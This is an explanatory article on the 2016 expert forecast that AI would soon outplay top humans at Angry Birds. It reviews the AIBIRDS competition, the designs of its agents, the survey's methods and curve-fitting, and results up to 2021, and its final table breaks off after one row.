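# The 2016 forecast that AI would soon beat the best humans at Angry Birds

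## The game, the competition and its results up to 2016

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a combined forecast that within three years, AI would play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players. In *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018), Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, who organised AIBIRDS, the yearly contest that set this goal, called the forecast a "severe underestimation" of the difficulty. No program had met the goal by 2019, and in late 2023 an article on the research news site AIhub, *Utilizing generative adversarial networks for stable structure generation in Angry Birds*, still described AI as short of human-level play.

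### The game

Angry Birds came out in 2009 and became one of the most popular phone games ever made. The player fires a fixed queue of birds from a slingshot on the left of the screen. Structures of wood, ice and stone blocks stand on the right, with green pigs in and around them. The player has to kill every pig before the birds run out. A pig dies when it takes enough damage from a bird or a falling object. Some levels also contain boxes of TNT that explode when hit.

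Birds come in five colours, each strong against some materials and weak against others. The player can tap once while a bird is in the air, before it touches anything, and the effect depends on the colour. *Angry-HEX* (Calimeri, Fink and colleagues, 2015), a paper about one of the competing programs, lists the effects. A blue bird splits into several small ones, a yellow bird speeds up and becomes very good at breaking wood, a black bird explodes, and a white bird drops an explosive egg while shooting upward. Red birds have no special power.

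A player earns points only by solving the level. The score depends on the damage done and the number of birds left over, and each unused bird is worth 10,000 points, according to *Creating a New Angry Birds Competition Track* (Verma, Ge and Renz, 2016). The two programs compared in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (Polceanu and Buche, 2014) scored roughly 19,000 to 69,000 points per level on the first nine levels of the original game, so a player who saves one bird can easily overtake a player who knocked down more blocks.

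Jochen Renz, the computer scientist at the Australian National University who runs the contest, describes a shot with three numbers in *AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015). The player chooses a release point (x, y), where the bird leaves the stretched slingshot, and a time t during the flight to tap. The release point determines the angle and speed of the shot. A solution to a level is a sequence of these triples that kills every pig.

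### Why it is hard for a program

The difficulty of Angry Birds is not obvious, because very young children play it successfully. A chess program can calculate the exact result of every legal move before making one, and its problem is to search the enormous number of continuations. An Angry Birds program cannot reliably predict the results of its shots. The game engine stores the mass, density and friction of every object, and anyone with those values could run the same simulation in advance. But players don't have them, so they learn what a shot does only by taking it, which uses up a bird.

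There are also far too many possible shots to try them all. The release point and the tap time are continuous in theory and very finely graded in practice, and small differences matter. Renz told The Leader, an Australian newspaper, in 2012 that a shot "only ten thousandths of a degree different" gives a completely different result.

Predicting one shot well may not be enough, because the first bird may have to open a path for the second. A program that plans ahead has to predict where the rubble will lie and then what the next bird could do to it, so any error in the first prediction carries over into the second. A single shot can also set off a long chain of events. In one level Renz describes, a good shot hits three round rocks at the top right, which then bring down the left half of the structure. People are very good at foreseeing such consequences, but Renz considered this unsolved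 for AI in unfamiliar surroundings. He thought a cartoon game was worth a research contest because a machine that handles real objects would need the same ability.

### The contest

AIBIRDS began in 2012, and its organisers hold it at an AI conference, often IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The first contest, however, took place at the AI 2012 conference in Sydney, and the 2014 contest at ECAI, the European AI conference. By then 36 teams from 16 countries had taken part.

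The organisers word their goal slightly differently from paper to paper. In *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2016) want agents (programs that play without human help) to play new levels "as good as or better than the best human players". In *The angry birds AI competition*, a report in *AI Magazine*, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2015) want agents to play better than the best human players. The survey used this stricter version.

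Each agent runs on a computer without internet access and plays the Chrome browser version of the game through a server. It can request screenshots of 840 by 480 pixels, which give it the same information as a person looking at the screen, and send back mouse actions. The organisers supply a vision module and a trajectory module, which teams can improve or replace. The vision module finds the known kinds of object in a screenshot and returns their type, position and approximate outline. The trajectory module takes a target point and a choice between a low shot and a high one, and returns a release point from which the bird should hit the target.

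Stephenson and colleagues set out the 2017 rules in detail. Each round gave the agents 30 minutes to play eight levels that no team had seen. Agents could play the levels in any order and replay them as often as time allowed, and only the best score on each solved level counted. After a qualifying round, quarter-finals and a semi-final, two agents met in a grand final. Earlier contests were similar. Calimeri and colleagues mention a 30-minute limit for ten levels and describe two qualifying rounds on the same set of levels, with the organisers' sample program providing a baseline score.

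This format makes winning the competition a noisy measure of skill. Stephenson and colleagues concede that the knock-out rounds give weaker agents a better chance than adding up scores across all levels would, and that swapping the levels of the semi-final and the final might have produced a different champion.

### People against programs: the rules

The forecast compared people with programs, which AIBIRDS does only in a side event, the Man vs Machine challenge. In 2017 the challenge used four new levels that had not appeared in the main contest. Each human player could enter once and had ten minutes for the four levels, in any order and with any number of retries. The four semi-finalist agents then played the same levels under the same time limit, and the person or program with the highest total score won.

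The 2012 match must have been longer, because the winning total was 565,000 points, far more than four levels of ordinary size can yield, and The Leader reported that one program was stuck on level 8 for most of an hour. Stephenson and colleagues give results for 2013 to 2016 without restating the rules.

Renz describes the human players as "typically conference participants", meaning AI researchers rather than recruited champions. A program that lost to them was therefore not better than the best players in the world. Beating all of them would not have been enough to show that a program had reached that level, because it would still have had to face people who play the game seriously.

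### Four early designs

The simplest competitor is the organisers' sample program, the naive agent. It takes the list of objects from the vision module, picks a pig at random, uses the trajectory module to calculate the low and high shots that would hit it, and picks one of the two at random. It ignores any blocks in the way. It sets the tap time by a fixed rule for each type of bird, based on the length of the flight.

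An agent this crude won the first contest in 2012. Verma and colleagues explain that, with unlimited retries, an agent choosing at random eventually targets the right pigs in the right order, and only its best attempt counts. In 2015 the organisers added a second track in which two agents took alternate shots at a level and had only one attempt at it. Two versions of the naive agent entered and both scored zero, while the winner, a program called IHSEV, scored 127,610. There were only four entrants, but the result fits the explanation well, and it means that an agent can score respectably in the main contest without much grasp of physics.

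Datalab, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, first entered in 2014 and won that year and the next. Its authors gave it four strategies:

- The pig strategy looks for a flight path that crosses as many pigs as possible.
- The building strategy finds connected groups of blocks that shelter pigs or stand near them, and aims at the block whose loss should do the most damage, judging by its size, shape, material and place in the structure.
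- The dynamite strategy ranks TNT boxes by the pigs, stone blocks and other TNT boxes close to them.
- The round-block strategy hits round blocks, or knocks away whatever holds them up, so that they roll.

For each shot, Datalab estimates how useful each strategy would be, given the level, the possible flight paths and the birds available, and picks the best. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) notes that it never plans beyond the current shot. Its designers built it from what they had noticed tends to work in Angry Birds, rather than from a model of physics in the usual sense.

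IHSEV, from the École nationale d'ingénieurs de Brest in France, tries to predict what each shot will do. In an early version described by Polceanu and Buche, the program rebuilds the level from the screenshot in Box2D, a freely available physics simulator. The supplied vision module drew only upright boxes around objects, so Polceanu and Buche added a step that recovers tilted ones. A slightly inaccurate reconstruction may collapse before any bird arrives, so the program freezes every object until something moving touches it.

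It then simulates 106 shots in parallel, each at an angle 0.01 radians from the next, covering a fan of about 60 degrees. For birds with a special power, it can also split each simulation into several with different tap times. Polceanu and Buche found that choosing the shot that kills the most pigs in simulation can go wrong, because a simulated shot sometimes succeeds by a fluke that the real game does not reproduce. They therefore judge each shot together with its close neighbours, so that an isolated success counts for little.

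They tested IHSEV against the naive agent on nine levels of the original game, four times each. IHSEV scored about 11% more points on average and failed to finish a level 4 times, compared with 22 for the naive agent. This is a large gain in reliability but a modest gain in points for a program that simulates physics. The nine levels contained only red birds, so the trial did not test the tap times. Neighbouring shots were also a little over half a degree apart, which is very coarse given the sensitivity that Renz described.

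Calimeri and colleagues used formal logic to build Angry-HEX, a joint project of the University of Calabria and the Vienna University of Technology. Its core is about 300 statements in a language for answer set programming, a method in which the programmer writes facts and rules and a general-purpose solver finds conclusions that satisfy all of them. Some statements are simple facts about the game, for example, that a blue bird has a damage value of 100 against ice and 10 against wood, while a yellow bird has the reverse values.

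For every object that a bird could reach, the solver estimates the damage that a hit would cause, including damage further down a chain of events. If block A topples onto block B, the push damage to B is

P(B) = P(A) × pushability(B) / 100,

where pushability is a number from experience that reflects shape and material (long rods go over easily). With a push damage of 80 for A and a pushability of 50 for B, for instance, B gets 40. Similar rules cover direct hits and falls. The program chooses the target with the highest expected damage to pigs and TNT, and uses damage to other objects to break ties.

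Logic rules of this kind handle continuous quantities poorly, so Angry-HEX uses ordinary code and Box2D to work out which object rests on which, what a given flight path would hit first, and whether one object can reach another when it falls. By 2017, according to Stephenson and colleagues, it also simulated its candidate shots and chose the one that killed the most pigs. The program, which uses no machine learning, has a second set of rules for choosing the next level and keeps a record of its opening targets so that it doesn't start the same level with the same target twice.

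Angry-HEX shows how unstable the rankings were. Calimeri, Fink and colleagues report in *AngryHEX*, their short paper on the 2013 version, that it came first of 20 in both qualifying rounds that year but was eliminated in the semi-finals. They suspected that the later levels had too many objects for it, but could not check because the organisers did not release those levels.

The organisers also ran the agents on 42 levels of the original game, which teams could study beforehand, with two hours for each half. According to figures Stephenson and colleagues published alongside the 2017 results, Datalab scored 2,007,850 points, Angry-HEX 1,534,160, the naive agent 1,439,660 and IHSEV 1,429,280. IHSEV had the most elaborate simulation, yet it scored slightly below the naive agent, which aims at pigs at random. Part of the reason is speed, since a slow program gets fewer retries. Polceanu and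 Buche had already run into the other part, which is that the simulated level differs slightly from the real one, and even a small mismatch can make a shot that works in simulation fail in the game.

All four of these leading programs also lack planning over several shots, although sequences of shots were one of the main reasons for calling the game hard. Datalab plans one shot ahead, IHSEV takes no account of the birds still to come, and Calimeri and colleagues listed multi-shot planning as future work.

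### Results, 2012 to 2016

Humans beat the programs in the first match, in Sydney. The Leader reported that there were 16 contestants, from as far away as Turkey and Brazil, and that their teams had had five weeks to write their programs. Dengji Zhao, who was playing Angry Birds for the first time, scored 565,000 points, 35,000 more than the best program. One entrant, Felix Andrews, had spent a month simulating possible flight paths, and said afterwards that the simulation "didn't match the world of Angry Birds". But Renz told the paper that this "was probably the last chance for humans to win".

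In Beijing in 2013, about half of the human players beat the best agent. The program that did best against people that year had only come third in the main contest. It was written by two undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Anjali Narayan-Chen and Liqi Xu. *Students game the system, train computer to play Angry Birds* (Barncard, 2013) describes how they trained it. About a dozen computers played 724,993 games, and the students used 224,916 clearly good shots and 168,549 clearly bad ones to teach the program which shots to prefer. Narayan-Chen said the people were "still way better than our software". This is consistent with only half of them beating it, since a program in the middle of the field can still be far behind the best players.

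In 2014, a third of the human players did better than the best agent. In both 2015 and 2016, the winning agent ranked in the top eighth of the human players. The table shows these results alongside the places of the three university programs in the main contest.

| Year | Datalab | IHSEV | Angry-HEX | Best program against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | – | 35,000 points behind the human winner |
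| 2013 | – | 8th | 4th | behind half of the players |
| 2014 | 1st | 4th | 7th | behind a third of the players |
| 2015 | 1st | 4th | 2nd | in the top eighth |
| 2016 | 3rd | 2nd | 7th | in the top eighth |

The share of human players who finished ahead of the programs fell from a half to a third to an eighth. In 2016 that trend suggested a program would win within a few years, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Stephenson and colleagues report the years from 2013 to 2016 only as fractions, without scores or the number of players. An eighth would mean about five people in a field of 40, but two in a field of 16. Both the players and the levels changed from year to year, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with the programs. The fractions also don't show how far ahead those people were, which is what matters if the target is the best player.

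Verma and colleagues wrote in 2016 that agents had gone from struggling with basic vision and aiming to playing as well as or better than many people. But they added that simple techniques had proved very effective on traditional levels, and they worried that these would not carry over to other problems. Renz had also become more cautious. In June 2015, a year before the survey, he and his co-organisers wrote in *AI Magazine* that despite significant improvements they were "still a long way from reaching the ultimate aim".

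## What the 2016 survey asked and what researchers answered

The three-year forecast comes from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues from Oxford and Yale. They wanted the views of everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

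The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues also compared the respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The respondents were somewhat less senior, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1 for the non-respondents, but the two groups were otherwise fairly similar.

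Most of the survey was about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and whether that would be good or bad. One part covered 32 milestones, which were narrow tasks ranging from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent got four of them at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each milestone. The Angry Birds forecast is based on 39 people's answers.

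### The question

The task was to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, shows that respondents also read that players of the game try to "efficiently destroy 2D block towers with a catapult", and that the task was the goal of the Angry Birds competition at IJCAI. A footnote gave the contest's website.

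The survey's description of Angry Birds gives respondents very little to go on. It leaves out the pigs and the fact that a program can't know the result of a shot in advance, so someone who had never played could easily picture a simple demolition game. It also omits how programs had done against people so far, although anyone who followed the footnote could have looked into it.

Respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would make that choice. The program would have to beat the best human players, not just visitors to a conference, but it would not need to exist yet, as long as a lab like DeepMind could build it within a year. A forecast that the task would be feasible by mid-2019 therefore allows for a working program as late as mid-2020. The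 AIBIRDS results are only indirect evidence of feasibility, since the leading entrants were small university teams.

Grace and colleagues asked about each milestone in two ways, and each person saw only one of them:

- The fixed-probabilities question asked for the number of years until the task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible.
- The fixed-years question asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's own text has 25 years in place of 20, but the questionnaire has 20.)

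Respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked, though a consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs either way. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI that outperforms people at every task, the median answer to one form of the question implied a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median answer to the other was only 30% for the same period.

### The answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both questions for every milestone. The table shows them for the four milestones respondents expected soonest, along with the paper's aggregate median, which combines both groups.

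| Milestone | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | Aggregate median | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90% / 95% / 99.5% | 3 years | 39 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 70% / 90% / 99% | 3.6 years | 37 |
| Fold laundry | 2 / 5.5 / 10 | 55% / 95% / 99% | 5.6 years | 30 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70% / 90% / 99% | 6 years | 24 |

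Angry Birds had the lowest aggregate median of all 32 milestones. The median was 8.8 years for outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games and 33.8 years for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition.

But Angry Birds came first on only one of the two questions. People who answered the fixed-probabilities question expected the poker milestone in three years and Angry Birds in four. Angry Birds led overall because the other group's median answer was a 90% chance within ten years, and no other milestone got more than 70%.

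These answers imply the following dates, counting from the middle of 2016:

| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Aggregate median | mid-2019 |
| 50% chance, fixed-probabilities question | mid-2020 |
| 90% chance, fixed-probabilities question | mid-2022 |
| 90% chance, fixed-years question | mid-2026 |

So the two groups differed by four years on when the task would be 90% likely. AI Impacts also found that, for most of the tasks and occupations, people gave later forecasts when they were given dates and asked for probabilities.

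### Why both "three years" and "four years" are quoted

Researchers who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of four years. The three-year figure comes from a calculation. News coverage sometimes confused the two figures. Lubin's article for the magazine Inverse, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, said the "median response" put the chance at 50% in three years, rather than four.

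To get the aggregate median, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a full curve that gives the probability for every future date. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx.

Here t is the number of years from the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three of a person's points, so the method uses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points.

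They then averaged everyone's fitted probabilities at each date to get the aggregate forecast. The aggregate median is the date at which that forecast reaches 50%.

We can illustrate this by treating each set of median answers as one person's. A gamma curve fitted to the first set (10% at 2 years, 50% at 4, 90% at 6) has a median of about 3.9 years. It misses each of the three points by a few percentage points, but it is a sensible summary of this person's beliefs.

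The second set (90% at 10 years, 95% at 20, 99.5% at 50) gives a very different result. The best-fitting curve has a median of about 0.1 years, or a little over a month, and puts roughly two-thirds of the probability in the first year. It is hard to believe that anyone meant this. The person gave no probability for any time before ten years, so the formula determines that part of the curve. Going from 90% to only 95% in the second decade implies a long tail, and a gamma curve can have such a tail and still reach 90% at ten years only by rising extremely fast at the start.

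A difference of four percentage points in the answer for 20 years moves the median by almost three years. If the person thought that every year brought the same chance of success, with a 90% chance of success within ten years, the median would be 3.0 years, which sounds much more reasonable. But that person would have to answer 99% for 20 years instead of 95%.

Averaging the two illustrative curves with equal weight gives a median of about 2.8 years, close to the published 3. Oddly, including the group with the later date for 90% makes the combined forecast earlier. This is only an illustration, and Grace and colleagues don't offer it as an explanation of their figure. They fitted 39 separate curves, and a set of median answers need not match any one person's beliefs. They acknowledged that the two forms of question led to different answers, and they averaged over both because they found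 no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which was more accurate.

Four years therefore seems the better summary of what researchers expected, because respondents actually gave that number for a 50% chance. However, it comes from only about half of the 39, assuming the random split was roughly even. Either figure is also only the point at which researchers thought AI was as likely as not to succeed. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question still saw a 10% chance that AI would fall short after six years.

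### What respondents could have known

The survey closed just before the 2016 contest. The conference programme, IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), scheduled the contest between programs for 14 July and the match against people for 15 July, more than two weeks after the last response. The most recent result any respondent could have known was from 2015.

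Given those results, a short forecast was defensible. The share of human players ahead of the best program had halved each year on average since 2013, to an eighth in 2015. If that had continued, only one player in 64 would have been ahead in 2018 and one in 128 in 2019. With a few dozen people at each match, a program would probably have beaten all of them by then. Renz wrote in 2015 that performance was "improving significantly" and pointed out that the two best teams of 2014 were both newcomers. That suggests easy gains remained.

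AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, less than two months before the survey opened. The IJCAI programme introduced the Angry Birds contest with the words "Now that Go has been solved". A few academics had already got an Angry Birds program into the top eighth of human players, so it was natural to think that a large lab could beat the best humans within a year, and the survey's definition of feasible encouraged that thought.

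But the comparison with Go has a weakness. According to a note in the questionnaire, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. It could play that many because the rules of Go are fully known, so a computer can simulate games very quickly. In the contest, programs had to play the live game from screenshots, without knowing its exact physics. The Wisconsin students of 2013 had collected fewer than a million games. A lab could have built its own fast copy of Angry Birds for training, but then the program would have had to handle every difference between the copy and the real game, and such differences had caused problems for the simulation-based agents.

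The trend was also weak evidence because it came from only three matches against conference visitors. A program that beat 127 of every 128 visitors might still lose to a serious player. The trend ended immediately, in July 2016, when the best program again finished in the top eighth.

Probably few respondents went through any of this. Grace and colleagues chose them because they had published at NIPS or ICML, while AIBIRDS took place at other conferences. They also assigned the milestones at random, not by specialty. Only a few dozen teams had ever entered the contest. The whole survey was meant to take 12 minutes, and the milestones alone called for 12 numbers, which left little time to look up contest results. Most of the 39 probably relied on a general sense of how fast AI was moving and how hard a children's game could be.

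The organisers, who did know the contest, were more cautious in what they wrote in 2015 and 2016. But they gave no dates, so it isn't possible to say how far apart the two groups were.

### The Metaculus question

A second forecast from the same year was about the contest itself. On 6 October 2016, the question *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* opened on Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the probability of future events (Metaculus, 2016). By the time the question closed on 1 June 2017, 70 people had made forecasts. Together they gave AI a 60% chance of winning, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 54% and 70%.

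This target was easier than the survey's, because a program only had to outscore whichever conference visitors turned up. It was also much closer in time. The forecasters could already have known about the disappointing result of July 2016, but they still thought a program would probably win at the next attempt.

The question resolved No. The International Center for Computational Logic reported in *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017) that a human player won.

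One miss at 60% proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on about four in ten such questions. The crowd's baseline score on Metaculus was −42.6, whereas a constant forecast of 50% would have earned zero. But the Metaculus forecasters, who had chosen this question themselves and had almost eight months to think about it, also expected too much of the programs. That makes it harder to blame the survey's result on its odd curve-fitting or on researchers who answered in a hurry.

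## People against programs from 2017 on

The programs lost the match that settled the Metaculus question, held in Melbourne in August 2017. Ten agents entered the main contest, and the best four then played four new levels against 45 people from the conference. Stephenson and colleagues report that 44 of the 45 beat every agent. Sebastian Rudolph, a computer scientist from Dresden, won with 178,290 points.

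| Player | Place in the main contest | Levels solved | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Rudolph | – | not reported | 178,290 |
| PlanA+ | 4th | 3 of 4 | 73,540 |
| IHSEV | 2nd | 3 of 4 | 71,020 |
| Eagle's Wing | 1st | 2 of 4 | 43,830 |
| Angry-HEX | 3rd | 1 of 4 | 22,920 |

PlanA+, from Sejong University in South Korea, did best of the four agents, although it had finished behind the other three in the main contest. The program is fairly simple. For every path to a pig or a TNT box, it counts the blocks of each material in the way and estimates whether the current bird can get through. On its next attempt at the level, it counts pixels instead of blocks.

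PlanA+ trailed Rudolph only partly because it failed a level. It averaged about 24,500 points on the three levels it solved, so the same score on the fourth would have raised its total to about 98,000, little more than half of Rudolph's.

A year earlier, the best agent had finished in the top eighth of the human players. For the 2017 match, the organisers made the levels much more complex and difficult "to up the stakes", and the agents couldn't cope with levels that needed a creative solution. The agents had probably not become worse, since Stephenson and colleagues thought they were still improving on more traditional levels. The 2016 and 2017 results therefore shouldn't be read as a trend.

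### Levels that punish the obvious shot

One level from the 2017 quarter-finals required agents to plan two shots together. Stone blocks on wooden supports protected a pig. The first bird had to break the supports so that the stones fell and exposed the pig, and the second bird could then kill it. According to Stephenson and colleagues, people can easily see this, but no agent solved the level. Most agents aimed directly at pigs or TNT, and they chose the best shot for the current bird without considering later birds.

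The organisers later tested this weakness with levels they called deceptive, in which the shot that looks best for the current bird leads to a bad outcome. They wanted to encourage agents to plan ahead, according to *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post that seems to repeat text from the contest's website.

*AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023) explains a level of this kind that Stephenson and Renz designed. Two wooden pillars stand between the slingshot and a pig, and stones will fall if a pillar breaks. The player has a blue bird and a yellow bird, and has to fire the blue one first.

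The right first shot is to waste the blue bird by firing it over the whole structure or against a stone block. The yellow bird can then smash through both pillars and hit the pig. The obvious first shot, firing the blue bird at the pillars, fails because blue birds are weak against wood. The bird breaks only one pillar, the stones come down, and the yellow bird can no longer solve the level.

An agent that ranks shots by the damage they do will choose the wrong first shot on this level, because the correct one does no damage. To solve the level on the first attempt, a player has to foresee that the stones will fall and ruin the yellow bird's shot.

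BamBirds, an agent from the University of Bamberg in Germany, can't foresee this, but it can find the solution by trial and error. It fires the blue bird at the wood, finds no plan for the yellow bird, and rules out that opening when it returns to the level. After a few bad openings, it fires the blue bird at a stone block. That shot has little effect, but the yellow bird then finishes the level. This method works when there are only a few tempting mistakes to rule out, because an agent in a contest final can try each level only about two to five times.

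### Were the levels fair?

There is some merit to the objection that the organisers changed the test just as the agents were getting good at it, and in the direction that agents found hardest. Stephenson and colleagues recommended that future contests include levels "difficult for agents but easy for human players". According to *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds*, the organisers said they had made the 2018 levels to eliminate agents that used simple brute force. Levels that are easy for agents and difficult for people, perhaps because they require a very precise angle, would be just as new, but the organisers didn't ask for those.

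However, the task is meant to test how well agents play new levels. The people in Melbourne hadn't seen the levels either, and they had the same ten minutes as the agents. An agent that plays well only on levels like the ones its designers studied hasn't reached the goal. The organisers also used only objects that occur in the game, and some of the 2017 contest levels came from level-generating programs that other researchers had written.

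The size of the human lead in 2017 depended heavily on the choice of levels. It probably overstates the gap on ordinary levels, though people were ahead on those too. *Using Restart Heuristics to Improve Agent Performance in Angry Birds* (Liu, Renz and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents were about 30% behind reasonable human players on "Poached Eggs", a series of levels from the original game. Those levels were not designed to defeat agents, and the teams could practise on them.

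Liu and colleagues also note that people often restart a level as soon as a shot goes wrong, whereas the agents of the time played on until they had failed. Restarting early saves time for another attempt, which matters when the contest counts only the best score on each level.

### Eagle's Wing and BamBirds

Eagle's Wing, which won the main contest in 2017, came from the University of Alberta and the company Zazzle. Like Datalab, it picks the most promising of a few fixed strategies for each shot. Both have strategies that target pigs, TNT and round objects. Eagle's Wing can also try to destroy as many blocks as possible, or hit the bottom blocks that keep a building stable.

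The program learned from a small set of practice levels to estimate how well each strategy would work. It used xgboost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. When none of the strategies fits a level, the program has nothing else to try.

BamBirds, developed largely by students, won the main contest in 2016 and 2019. It turns the screenshot into a list of logical statements, such as that one block supports another or that a structure protects a pig. It then uses hand-written rules to generate possible shots. For example, if an ice block supports a stone above a pig, one possible shot is to hit the ice so that the stone falls on the pig.

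The program gives each suggestion a confidence value, using estimates learned from recorded games. It lowers the value if a later bird would suit the same target better, a simple form of planning ahead. After each shot, it compares the bird's actual flight with the predicted one and corrects its estimates of the slingshot's position and the scale of the picture.

Wolter and colleagues make little use of physics simulation because they think it becomes unreliable on complex levels. They cite the 2016 contest, where the levels became more complex from round to round. IHSEV, the simulation-based agent from Brest, outscored BamBirds by 470,940 to 280,390 in the quarter-finals and by 562,820 to 406,200 in the semi-finals, but lost the final to BamBirds by 288,720 to 451,250.

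Three rounds are not much evidence, though, and the following year's results suggest the opposite. On the difficult levels of the 2017 match against people, IHSEV came within 3,000 points of the best agent. BamBirds didn't qualify for that match because it finished ninth of ten in the main contest.

Wolter and colleagues also tested BamBirds outside the contest, on 131 competition levels with five minutes for each. It failed to solve 32, about a quarter. When they let it consider its riskiest shots from the start, rather than only when it had no other options left, it failed on 36. The experiment had no human players, but it is a better guide to the program's reliability than a single knock-out round.

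### DQ-Birds and learning from play

Most of these agents relied on strategies that people had written. By 2016 the obvious alternative was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. DeepMind had used it to play Atari games from the screen image alone.

In 2017, AngryBNU, a deep reinforcement learning agent from Beijing Normal University, scored 1,382,540 points on the 42 known levels, close to the naive agent's total. It scored zero on the new levels in both AIBIRDS rounds it played. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that it had adapted too closely to the levels it trained on.

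DQ-Birds, which Ekaterina Nikonova and Jakub Gemrot entered in 2018, did better. They adapted the kind of network that DeepMind had used for Atari. It takes a screenshot, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimates the value of firing at each whole-number angle from 0 to 90 degrees. The value of angle a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E stands for the expected value, r₁ is the reward for this shot, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the shots after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the score divided by the highest score that the program or any of the volunteers had reached on that level.

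After a shot that earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training moves the old estimate towards

r + γQ⁻(s′, a*).

Here a* is the angle that the current network rates highest in the new situation, and Q⁻ is the value that an older copy of the network gives that angle. If one network both chose the angle and estimated its value, it would tend to choose angles it had overrated, and the estimates would become too high.

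Since the formula includes rewards from later birds, such a network could in principle learn to waste a bird when that helps the next one. But it would need experience with many different levels, and DQ-Birds trained on only 21. Nikonova and Gemrot collected over 115,000 screenshots from these levels. The program waited five seconds before each screenshot to let the blocks settle, and these waits alone took more than six days.

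The agent did fairly well on the levels it knew. Nikonova and Gemrot compared its total for the 21 levels with those of four volunteers:

| Player | Experience | Total for 21 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Human 3 | played almost every day | 1,191,660 |
| Human 4 | had played a lot in the past | 1,152,830 |
| Human 1 | at least four years | 1,019,190 |
| DQ-Birds | trained on these levels | 1,007,189 |
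| Human 2 | had played a few times | 983,840 |

DQ-Birds lost to three of the four people, one of them only narrowly. It failed level 18, where a typical score would have put it in third place. The volunteers had a large advantage because they could replay each level until they thought they had reached their best score. But the test used familiar levels and very few players, so even a win would not have met the goal.

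The agent was much weaker on new levels, failing most of the ten that Nikonova and Gemrot tried. In the 2018 quarter-finals it solved three of eight levels and scored 185,869 points, compared with 405,260 for the leader, Eagle's Wing. It placed sixth of nine, ahead of Angry-HEX.

MYTBirds, another neural network agent that year, had trained on more than 100 levels but solved only one of the eight. Its team had used a clone of Angry Birds with slightly different physics, and Nikonova and Gemrot suspected that this caused its poor result. Teams that wanted to use deep learning had to choose between a few levels of the real game and many levels of an imperfect copy.

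### The contests from 2018 to 2023

The 2018 contest took place in Stockholm. BamBirds scored 427,420 points in the semi-finals, where no other agent got more than 281,560, but it lost the final to the 2017 version of Eagle's Wing. A 2018 version of Eagle's Wing also entered, but scored about 82,000 points less than the 2017 version in the quarter-finals.

*BamBirds Flying High*, which the University of Bamberg published before the match against people, called beating the best human player "even tougher". Nikonova and Gemrot's account of the 2018 contest doesn't give the result of that match either.

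In July 2019, three years after the survey and therefore at its aggregate median forecast, the organisers asked whether this could be the year that AI would surpass human performance at Angry Birds. Their question, in *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), shouldn't be counted as a forecast. Renz also co-wrote the paper that put agents about 30% behind people that same year.

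IJCAI announced both the contest and the Man vs Machine challenge for 14 August 2019 in Macao. BamBirds won the contest, beating SimbaDD in the final, a simulation-based agent from the same Dresden research group as Rudolph, the human winner of 2017. The group's announcement, *Vice World Champion in the AI Birds Challenge!* (International Center for Computational Logic, 2019), doesn't report a result for the Man vs Machine challenge.

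There was apparently no contest in 2020. Agent X, which Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University had built from BamBirds' code, won in 2021. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions* describes that code as being from "the previous competition", and Wolter and colleagues identify it as the 2019 version.

Lutalo had changed a parameter so that the agent explored more. Agent X beat the new BamBirds by 257,330 to 168,290 in the final, after losing to it by 270,200 to 312,910 in the previous round. As in 2018, an agent based on older code beat a newer version of the same program. Results varied so much from round to round that this doesn't prove progress had stopped, but it hardly suggests that agents were rapidly approaching the best human players.

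| Year | Conference | Winner of the main contest | People against programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | IJCAI, Melbourne | Eagle's Wing | a person won, 178,290 to 73,540 |
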